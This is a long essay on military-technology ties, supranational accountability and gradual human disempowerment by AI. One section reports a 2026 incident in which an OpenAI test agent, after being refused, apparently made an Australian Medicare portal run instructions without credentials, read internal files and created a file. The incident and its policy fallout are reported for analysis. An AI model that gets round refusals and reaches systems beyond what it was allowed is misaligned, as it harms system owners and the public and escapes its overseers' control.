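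Military work gives a supplier more than revenue. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft, depends on government orders, while Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their profits from civilian customers, so they can bargain harder. Coveri and colleagues think the platforms want military work anyway, because it makes them hard to replace and gives the government a reason not to challenge their power. In lecture slides from February 2026, Guarascio adds that wars such as those in Ukraine and Gaza let companies refine new technologies, which strengthens their bargaining position.

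The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes a more immediate motive in *Artificial Power* (2025). Building large models is so expensive that firms try to reduce their risk with subsidies and steady public contracts, often from prisons, police or the military. The institute also argues that talk of an AI arms race with China benefits the industry by making support for companies look like national strategy and helping them avoid regulatory scrutiny.

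People then begin to move between the two sides. *The military-digital complex* (Guarascio, 2025) gives several examples. Doug Beck left Apple to head the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, joined Amazon's board. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four current or former executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. An innocent explanation is that few other people understand the work. But an official who hopes to join a supplier has a reason not to annoy it, and an official who came from one may readily accept its view of a problem.

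Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to interfere. In 2006 customers sued AT&T for helping the NSA to monitor communications without warrants. Two years later Congress gave such companies retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the suit. Suits against the government over surveillance had little more success. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not sue because they could not show that the government was watching them, and the government kept its targets secret.

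Legislators have a similar problem. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but he could not say so. In Bovens's terms, the Senate committee was a forum that could question Clapper but not openly judge his answer. Eisenhower had relied on "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to keep the arms industry in check, but citizens can't know about programmes that their senators may not describe.

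Coveri and colleagues argue that, by this stage, security agencies and technology companies cannot easily do without each other. The agencies would struggle to run surveillance, cyber-defence or satellite communications without the companies, and the companies need their home government to open foreign markets and settle disputes with other states. In return, the companies act as the government's "eyes and ears" abroad, as the East India Company once did for Britain. Coveri and colleagues cite reports from late 2022 that Twitter had approved and protected a network of accounts run by the US military.

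The weakest part of this account is the claim that contracts protect firms from regulation. The AT&T case fits it well, but the law in that case protected companies from being sued for what the government had asked them to do. Protection from antitrust or privacy law would be a much larger favour, and clear examples of that are harder to find.

### What the agencies have bought

The anthropologist Roberto González tried to measure the relationship in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project. He added up the maximum values of the largest publicly known contracts that American military and intelligence agencies gave to major technology firms between 2018 and 2022. The total was at least $53 billion.

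A ceiling is the most that an agency may spend under a contract, and agencies often spend far less. The Army's agreement to buy augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft had a ceiling of $21.9 billion. Some soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and the Army had spent only a small part of that sum when Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons start-up, in 2025. Ceilings can therefore inflate González's total, but the total also omits classified contracts that were never disclosed.

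Some of the main contracts of that period, and of 2025 and 2026, are these:

| Year | Buyer | Supplier | Purpose | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Army | Microsoft | Augmented-reality headsets | $21.9 billion |
| 2022 | NSA | Amazon | Cloud computing | $10 billion |
| 2022 | Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Cloud computing | $9 billion, shared |
| 2025 | Defense Department | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Advanced AI models | $200 million each |
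| 2025 | Army | Palantir | Software and data | $10 billion |
| 2026 | Army | Anduril | Software, hardware and services | $20 billion |

The contracts for AI models are tiny compared with the companies' other business. By August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. A company with high revenue can still lose money, and the AI Now Institute's point in 2025 was that the firms were doing so. But $200 million, even if the Pentagon spent all of it in a single year, would be only half of one per cent of that revenue, a small hedge against losses.

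Palantir and Anduril have the largest recent contract ceilings, partly because the Army used each agreement to merge many existing or separate purchases into one. Still, both companies rely on government customers much more than Amazon or Google does. In that respect, they resemble the arms manufacturers Eisenhower had in mind more than the platforms Coveri and colleagues describe.

Spending is therefore poor evidence that the big platforms need the Pentagon. The stronger claim is that the Pentagon needs them, which depends on how hard they would be to replace. The Pentagon has itself worried about this. In 2021, after a long legal fight with Amazon, it cancelled a $10 billion cloud contract it had awarded to Microsoft alone, and the following year it divided the replacement among four companies. That gave it some choice, though all four are large American technology firms with similar interests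 in how Congress regulates them.

### Decisions to go to war

Miah Hammond-Errey, an Australian security scholar who worked in government for 18 years, argues in *Architectures of AI* (2026) that a small number of technology companies, most of them American, control much of the data, computing power, connectivity, energy and skilled staff that AI needs. She calls these inputs the "architectures of AI" and asks whether dependence on suppliers could affect a government's decision to use force.

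Hammond-Errey describes three ways a technology company could act on a government. The company could coerce the government by withdrawing a service or threatening to. It could influence the government through its part in making policy, or through the social media feeds from which voters learn about a conflict. It could also offer an incentive, such as access to a capability the government would otherwise lack. Hammond-Errey thinks smaller states have the most to fear. In 2024, for example, Australia announced an AU$2 billion partnership with Amazon for a cloud to hold its top-secret military and intelligence data. An Australian cabinet deciding whether to join a war would then rely on a foreign company's systems for some of its information.

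Hammond-Errey's best evidence comes from Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, at least 18 American technology companies offered services to support Ukraine's war effort, often for free. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and it was disrupted at key moments. She quotes another analyst's observation that companies were providing services vital to the country's survival "because they choose to". The Pentagon later signed a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink in Ukraine, which made the arrangement more conventional.

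These events concern how Ukraine fought a war that Russia had started. Hammond-Errey gives no case in which a company changed a government's decision to go to war, and she notes that researchers know surprisingly little about how governments outside the United States make such decisions. Her evidence on public opinion is weaker. She mentions that in 2014, 97 per cent of Russians did not believe that Russian separatists had shot down flight MH17, an airliner that crashed in eastern Ukraine. That is good evidence of what controlled media can do, but the Russian state controlled those media, not an American platform.

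Her argument about coercion doesn't depend on such a case, though. A government that knows a supplier could cut off its intelligence systems may rule out some options without ever receiving a threat. This would be what Lukes calls control over what people can raise, and researchers would find almost no trace of it.

### China's military-civil fusion

Australia depends on Amazon far more than Amazon depends on Australia. Most countries are in a similar position, with little bargaining power over the firms they depend on, so the account of mutual dependence fits them badly. China is a better comparison, because Guarascio considers its digital industry the only one comparable to America's.

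In 2015 Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy. It aims to let the armed forces draw on civilian research, companies and investment, and to let civilian industry benefit from military work. Guarascio sees a Chinese version of the mutual dependence between technology firms and the state. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, has a joint venture with the arms manufacturer Norinco, and the search company Baidu has one with CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group. The heads of large technology companies sit on senior Communist Party committees. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, has taken part in digital surveillance in Xinjiang.

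The Party has much more power over its companies, however. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The listing was expected to raise more money than any before it. In 2021 China's competition authority fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, despite the company's usefulness to the security agencies.

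Suppliers and officials in China therefore seem to work together much as they do in the United States, but the suppliers get little protection in return. A complex in Eisenhower's sense is hard to hold to account because no one directs it. The Communist Party directs military-civil fusion, or at least claims to, but no independent court or contested election can hold it to account.

China's military-civil fusion is also less complete than its name suggests. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often described an unfinished plan as if China had already carried it out. They also noted that Chinese planners had studied the ties among the Pentagon, American universities and American companies, and hoped to copy some of them. If the AI Now Institute is right that talk of an arms race helps American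 firms, those firms benefit from fear of a policy that partly imitates their own relationship with the Pentagon.

### Whether the term explains anything

Some people who share Eisenhower's worry want to drop his phrase. Responsible Statecraft's *Time to Retire the Phrase 'Military Industrial Complex'* argues that the phrase is out of date, leaves out Congress and hints at a conspiracy. It proposes "National Security Establishment", which would cover the Pentagon, Congress, the defence industry, think tanks, lobbyists and media outlets that the industry sponsors. This broader term is more complete, but it makes it harder to say which institutions remain outside and could act as a check.

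The view's vagueness is a serious problem because it lets the view fit any outcome. In April 2025 the US government in effect barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China. A proponent could say the state was using a company as a weapon against a rival. That summer the government agreed to allow the sales for a share of the revenue, and the same proponent could say the company had got its way. Coveri and colleagues leave themselves open to this objection when they say that mutual dependence does not rule out conflict.

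Conflicts between agencies and firms are common. The journalist Shane Harris described a "military-Internet complex" in his book *@War* (2014), but a reviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that it would last as long as Eisenhower's military-industrial complex. Companies had been trying to distance themselves from the government since Snowden's leaks, because customers wanted security. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the work. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models.

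Defenders of the thesis reply that the work continued in each of the later cases. Microsoft and Amazon took on work for Maven, and after the break with Anthropic, rival firms made deals to put their models on classified networks. In February 2025, Google itself dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. On this view, the complex is a set of roles, and it survives a company's departure because another company fills the role.

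This is a good reply to the claim that quarrels disprove the complex, but it weakens the claim of mutual dependence. If the Pentagon can replace Google with Microsoft, it does not depend on Google, and Google has less bargaining power than Coveri and colleagues suggest. At most, the Pentagon depends on a small group of companies, any one of which it can do without. These companies have power over the government only when they all want the same thing, such as lighter regulation, or all refuse the same thing, which has not happened with military work.

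Critics also say that the complex is a loose assemblage that cannot act. List and Pettit's account of group agency supports them, since the Pentagon, Amazon and a senator who wants a data centre in her state have no common procedure for forming a view. Defenders can accept this, because Eisenhower's phrase "whether sought or unsought" already allowed for influence that nobody planned. But they should then stop writing about what the complex wants and direct their complaints at its members, such as the agency that signed a contract, the board that approved it or the committee that never asked about it.

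In 1958 Robert Dahl proposed a test for theories like Mills's. He wrote that anyone who claims an elite rules should define the group, find important decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of others, and show that it regularly prevails. The best test cases for the complex are decisions on which the security agencies and their main suppliers agree but regulators, judges or legislators oppose them. The thesis would be weakened if the agencies and suppliers often lost, if companies with large security contracts fared no better with regulators than similar companies without them, or if an agency could change suppliers quickly and cheaply.

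The evidence so far is mixed. The US government has won two large antitrust cases against Google, over search and over advertising, while Google was one of its military cloud suppliers. The AI Now Institute itself counts the litigation as a major legal victory. But in September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Large technology companies had supported the moratorium, and its backers had presented it as necessary for competing with China. The security agencies had no obvious stake in either dispute, so neither is quite the test Dahl's method requires.

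The AT&T case comes closer, because the company and the intelligence agencies wanted the same immunity and got it over the objections of the people suing. One such case proves little, and a fair sample would be hard to collect because much of the necessary information is classified. Researchers would need to know which companies hold the most sensitive contracts and what the agencies asked Congress to do for them.

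## The view that power has moved beyond the reach of any one state

Even if Congress could restrain America's technology companies, most of the people those companies affect live in other countries and do not vote for Congress. Some writers argue that supra-national powers now make important decisions. These are bodies or firms that have power over people in many countries, but that none of those countries controls on its own.

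States create some of these bodies, such as the United Nations (UN) and the World Bank, by treaty. Voters choose a government, and the government sends a representative to a council or board, which oversees the staff. If the staff harm people in a distant village, the villagers' complaint has to pass back through all of these people, most of whom represent somebody else.

Companies acquire their reach by owning infrastructure that people in many countries use, such as data centres or AI models, without any government having to delegate power to them. A company's customers can at least read the contract and leave, but people it affects who have never been its customers do not have that option.

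### Seven ways to hold a distant body to account

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane considered what accountability could mean without a world government. They distinguished two models of who should judge the powerful. Under the participation model, the people a decision affects should judge, while under the delegation model, whoever granted the power should. In a democracy voters are roughly both, so the difference seldom matters, but in world politics the two groups can be almost entirely separate.

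Grant and Keohane thought it futile to copy national elections at a global level, because no global public exists to vote in them. They looked instead for mechanisms that already restrain powerful organisations some of the time, and found seven:

| Mechanism | Who judges | Typical sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | Dismissal or a stalled career |
| Supervisory | States or boards that oversee the organisation | A new head or a narrower mandate |
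| Fiscal | Funders | Less money |
| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Orders, damages or penalties |
| Market | Investors and customers | Taking their business elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Refusing to cooperate |
| Public reputational | The press, the public and other organisations | Loss of standing |

The first four rest mainly on delegation, so they work best for those who granted the power. Outsiders are more likely to succeed with the other three, though only people with money to move can exert market pressure. On this account the World Bank is quite accountable, but chiefly to the rich states that fund it and hold most of the votes.

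### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, which had recorded no cases for at least a century. Peacekeepers had recently arrived from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and sewage from their UN camp ran into a tributary of Haiti's longest river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill.

A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits but obliges it to provide some other way of settling private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission, which nobody ever set up. When about 5,000 cholera victims asked for compensation in 2011, the UN took over a year to reply that their claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, and in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) a federal appeals court agreed with the US government that the UN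 kept its immunity even if it had broken its promise to offer an alternative.

There is good reason for the UN's immunity from national courts, since a hostile government could otherwise use its own courts to stop a peacekeeping mission. But that doesn't explain why the UN refused to set up a commission of its own. Member states could have insisted on one, although they would have had to pay whatever it awarded.

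Damage to the UN's reputation eventually had a small effect. In 2016 Philip Alston, an independent expert reporting to the UN on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". That December Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised for not having done enough about the outbreak, but did not accept legal liability. He proposed a $400 million programme funded by voluntary donations, and states gave only a small fraction of that amount.

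### The fishermen and the development bank

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, agreed in 2008 to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant's hot waste water and coal dust were ruining their catch and crops. In 2013 the IFC's ombudsman found that the IFC had not supervised the project properly. Management disputed this, and the ombudsman had no power to order the IFC to act.

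Budha Ismail Jam and others sued in Washington in 2015, relying on a 1945 American statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts in 1945, but the law later changed to allow suits over their commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the organisations' immunity had shrunk along with that of governments. Justice Breyer, dissenting, feared that lawsuits would hamper development lenders.

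The villagers still lost, because the exception covers only suits based on commercial activity in the United States, and the lower courts held that their suit was based on conduct in India. The ruling would not have helped the Haitians either, because the UN has separate immunity under a treaty, which the 1945 statute does not limit.

Both groups had to go to an American court because the organisations had their headquarters in New York and Washington. When such an organisation harms people, the law of its host country can matter more to them than whether their own government has a seat on its board.

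### Firms as governors

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on technology and international law, argues that the most important divide over AI may be between governments and companies, rather than between the West and China or between rich and poor countries. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, yet companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022. Chesterman describes the governance problem as an inverse relationship between interest and leverage. Users would like AI companies restrained but can do little about it, while the companies could restrain themselves but would lose profits.

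Chesterman compares these companies to the East India Company, which ruled territory and had its own army. Today's companies have neither, though he thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain took over the Company's territories and troops and put a minister in charge who answered to Parliament. So a state can recover power from a company, though in this case Indians had no say in electing the Parliament that took control.

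Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call both states and large companies "global governors" and apply Lukes's three dimensions of power to them. A company can lobby a legislator, control the scarce computing capacity needed to train advanced models, or change what people consider normal, as Amazon may have done by selling doorbells that film the street.

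They mention contact tracing during the Covid pandemic, which is perhaps the clearest case of a company's decision overriding a government's. In 2020 France and Britain both wanted phone apps that stored records of people's contacts centrally. Apple and Google offered tools only for apps that kept the records on each phone, and Apple refused a French request to relax the Bluetooth limits that hindered centralized apps. Britain gave up its design that June. Many security researchers thought the companies were right about privacy, but the companies had still decided a question of public health policy that elected governments wanted to decide themselves.

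Srivastava and Bullock don't conclude that companies are replacing states. Only states can join the UN or sign peace treaties, and they guard that privilege, but in practice they do much of their work through companies. The European Union regulates American cloud providers as a threat to its "digital sovereignty" and also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". Nvidia encourages governments to invest in "sovereign AI" and stands to gain because it sells the chips.

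### The Medicare portal

In 2026 Australia had to deal with one of these companies after an apparent intrusion into a government website. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending as part of an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

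OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister tabled these documents in Parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

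Nobody in Australia had noticed the incident. OpenAI found it while reviewing old test runs, which it had started doing after its agents broke into the technology firm Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline.

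The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. By then a minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman of OpenAI about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

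Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, saying that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent had found a way round. Two days later, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI described the agent running instructions on the server, which suggests that it did more than open an unlocked page. But neither side had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not settle the question.

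A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, but had delayed because it wanted more facts. He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

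On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies, but did not publish the full report. It plans a regulator that can impose large fines. According to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), the regulator would make developers report serious incidents quickly, let outside experts test their models and publish their safety plans. None of this is law yet, and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The review itself asks officials to consider reporting requirements but does not create any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

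### What Australia could compel

OpenAI acted voluntarily when it apologised to Australia, gave an account of events and publicly answered legislators' questions. An Australian committee has no practical way to enforce a summons in California. The documents Parliament saw in November came from the Australian government's own files. The law also did not require OpenAI to report what its agent had done. Companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech news report from Computertrends.

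Criminal law offered less recourse than one might expect, mainly for reasons other than distance. Australia's Criminal Code covers conduct abroad that causes unauthorised access to computers in Australia. But the basic offence requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and probably nobody at OpenAI did. It also protects only data behind some form of access control, so the open address in the portal's code could matter a great deal. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

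The review suggested getting round the problem of intention with a "failure to prevent" offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would be guilty if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Like command responsibility in war, this would make someone answer for failing to control a subordinate. Australia could probably collect a fine from any company that wanted to keep doing business there.

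A duty to report may achieve less than its supporters hope. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about an incident it had documented. Services Australia already has a legal duty to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors found the agency took 50 days or more in 117 of 165 cases.

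The Australian government also wants investment, among other things, from these companies. Its cybersecurity agencies have urged it to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia so that the government can gain "access and influence" over them. The agencies evidently think a state has more power over a company whose machines are on its territory.

### Networks have hubs

The main objection to the idea that power has escaped the state is that some states can use global networks to exercise power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that these networks look decentralised but tend to develop hubs. A bank gains most from joining the payments system that other banks already use, so traffic collects in a few places. Those places lie in some state's territory or depend on something that state controls. If the state also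 has suitable laws and agencies, it can watch what passes through the hub and shut its enemies out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's American data centre. In 2018 SWIFT cut off several Iranian banks after Washington reimposed sanctions that the European Union opposed. SWIFT had European regulators, but it gave way because it depended on its place in the American financial system.

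AI has similar hubs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, including chips made abroad with American technology. Srivastava and Bullock treat such controls as a way for the United States to entrench its lead. American cloud companies must also comply with valid American orders for data, even if they store the data overseas. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

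The hub state can also use a company against an international body. The International Criminal Court has more than 120 member states, not including the United States. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

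Farrell and Newman's argument seems largely right about the companies. OpenAI's power is beyond the reach of Australia, but not of the United States, which could order the company to report every foreign system its agents enter. That would not give Australians redress, because they cannot vote in American elections, and Washington has already criticised Australia's rules for technology firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Tighter American control would make OpenAI more accountable to Americans, but Australians would then depend on a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

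The power of a hub state also has limits. Farrell and Newman say that a state needs the right domestic institutions to exploit a hub, so a state with few AI laws may have less control over its AI companies than the data centres on its territory suggest. Each use of a chokepoint also encourages others to build around it. Later in 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

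### An authority over AI, and over whom it answers to

Countries without a hub might do better together, and several proposals would give them a shared institution. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for the most advanced AI projects. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further that year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a single facility, run by many states, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI.

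Either plan is attractive because it could bind every leading company at once, including those in rival states. No government would then have to worry that its own caution would give a rival the lead. Smaller states would also gain a formal voice in decisions that American and Chinese companies now make without them.

Chesterman draws on the historian Waqar Zaidi's account of two discouraging precedents, the failed campaigns to put military aircraft, and later atomic energy, under international control. The UN Charter provides for states to make forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no state has concluded one in eighty years. Chesterman also doubts the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons need particular materials and are hard to hide, whereas "AI" covers a vast range of software. The governments that created the IAEA had also seen the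 destruction of Hiroshima, while AI has produced no comparable evidence of harm.

His comparison is weaker for the most advanced models. Training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use enough electricity to be noticeable. Inspectors might be able to count these chips even if they could never keep track of all AI software. Counting them would be less useful if developers learned to train equally capable models with far less computing power.

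If states did create a strong body, they would need a way to hold it to account. Most of Grant and Keohane's mechanisms would work poorly on an exclusive project like MAGIC. It would have no competitors for customers to turn to, and no peer organisation would know enough to criticise its work. Its member states could supervise it, but the states that hosted or funded it would probably dominate, as they do at the World Bank. If it had the UN's immunity, courts would dismiss claims from people it harmed, as they did with the Haitians' claims.

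A treaty could fix part of this by waiving immunity for certain claims and setting up a tribunal before the project began work. But the tribunal's orders would be useful only if somebody could enforce them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), argued that merging the leading American and allied efforts would remove a check that competing developers place on one another. The worry is stronger for a project that includes the whole world. States could threaten to leave, but the ban on rival projects would prevent them from building a replacement.

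An inspectorate would be safer in this respect, because it would not own the technology it inspects and the developers would remain separate. But it would also be easier to defy. In 1993, for example, the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

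## The view that institutions could slip from human control with no one seizing them

In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through lawful, ordinary decisions. Their scenario involves no coup and no sudden leap in AI. A company might automate its accounts department, for example, or a ministry might start to trust a computer's forecast over its own economists'. International inspectors could count chips and look for forbidden projects, but they would have nothing to report if people lost control of their institutions in this way.

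### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. They think AI threatens both kinds of influence, and that people tend to overlook the second.

Companies that need people's work have to offer something in return. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the same danger, gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry. Wages also turn workers into customers, so other companies make what they want. If AI could do the work for less, employees would have little to gain by threatening to leave, and companies could keep selling to one another even after households stopped buying much. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy suppliers to prosper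 in such an economy while café chains close.

People create and spread the ideas in a culture. This offers some protection, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. AI systems can already write articles and songs, and they increasingly read and summarise them for others. An idea could therefore spread between these systems whether or not it benefited anyone.

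People pay a state's taxes, staff its offices and carry its weapons, and they can refuse. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers had gathered to stop them but let them pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Michigan's clerks were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, which was a much smaller check of the same kind. A government that replaced its clerks with software and, eventually, many of its soldiers with drones would no longer face either check.

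History gives this premise some support. Drago and Laine cite an account of ancient warfare in which scarce bronze gave power to a small elite of charioteers, until iron let rulers arm many more ordinary men. Power then spread more widely and inequality fell. This explanation relies heavily on one metal and probably leaves a lot out, but rulers plausibly treat people better when they need more of them.

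### How the dependence could end

The second premise is that AI will remove this dependence. To do so, AI must be able to do nearly everything people do, and more cheaply. Drago and Laine describe how this might happen inside a large company. The company first stops hiring junior staff, because a hiring freeze is easier than sacking people. As AI improves, the company makes existing staff redundant, eventually including middle managers. Finally, the board decides that software runs the company better than its chief executive does. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They also expect robots to lag behind software, and guess that politicians will be among the last to be replaced, since most people want a human in that job.

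The third premise is that competition can push leaders to replace people with AI even if they don't want a world without human workers. A chief executive who keeps her employees because she is loyal to them may lose business to one who replaces them with AI, and a government that insists on human officers may fear an enemy whose drones react faster. A law that binds all the companies in a country removes some of this pressure, but not the pressure from competitors abroad.

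The fourth premise is that the three systems usually correct one another. When an employer treats people badly, they can vote for a labour law, and when a government treats them badly, they can strike or read a critical newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies could weaken together. People without wages have less to give to campaigns or newspapers, while the companies that have replaced them with AI can fund both and use their influence to loosen the rules on themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity has been resilient because it has many parts that fail for different reasons. If banks, courts and newspapers all relied on the same few AI models, they could make the same mistake at once.

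### A government that lives on a few firms

Drago and Laine compare a state in this position to one that depends on oil. Economists call such a country a rentier state because its government gets most of its money from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. These governments often neglect their people, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive to look after people, with AI in place of oil.

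Some invented figures show how the incentive changes. Workers in an imaginary country earn a total of $400 billion a year, and the government takes a quarter of it in taxes on wages and spending. The country's four AI firms pay another $5 billion in tax. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, total wages have fallen to $100 billion, and the four firms pay $175 billion. The largest firm pays 40 per cent of the four firms' total in both years.

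| Invented figures, in $ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 400 | 100 |
| Tax from wages and spending, at 25% | 100 | 25 |
| Tax from the four AI firms | 5 | 175 |
| Total revenue | 105 | 200 |
| Revenue lost if all workers strike for a month | 8.3 (8%) | 2.1 (1%) |
| Revenue lost if the largest AI firm leaves | 2 (2%) | 70 (35%) |

Now suppose a training scheme costs $3 billion a year and raises everyone's wages by 4 per cent. Before the change, it adds $16 billion to wages and so $4 billion to revenue, and the government gains $1 billion a year. Afterwards, it adds only $4 billion to wages and so $1 billion to revenue, and the government loses $2 billion a year. The government can afford the scheme more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to fund it.

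The last two rows of the table matter more for democracy. A finance minister who once worried about a general strike would now worry about losing one company. If that company threatened to move abroad over a safety rule that most voters wanted, the 70 billion at stake would give her a strong reason to take its side.

But the voters in this example still have their votes, and a party that promised to share out the $175 billion could expect to do well. The figures alone don't show that a government would stop listening to voters. Drago and Laine's argument also depends on votes losing their force once people can no longer back them up by withholding work or taxes. Before the change, a government that cancelled an election would have needed thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate and would have risked a ruinous strike, whereas afterwards the strike would cost it 1 per cent of its revenue.

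### What oil did to democracy

The best-known evidence on oil comes from the political scientist Michael Ross. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, he found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that scholars have cited his study almost 4,000 times, and that many hundreds of books and articles have linked resources to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil war or slow growth.

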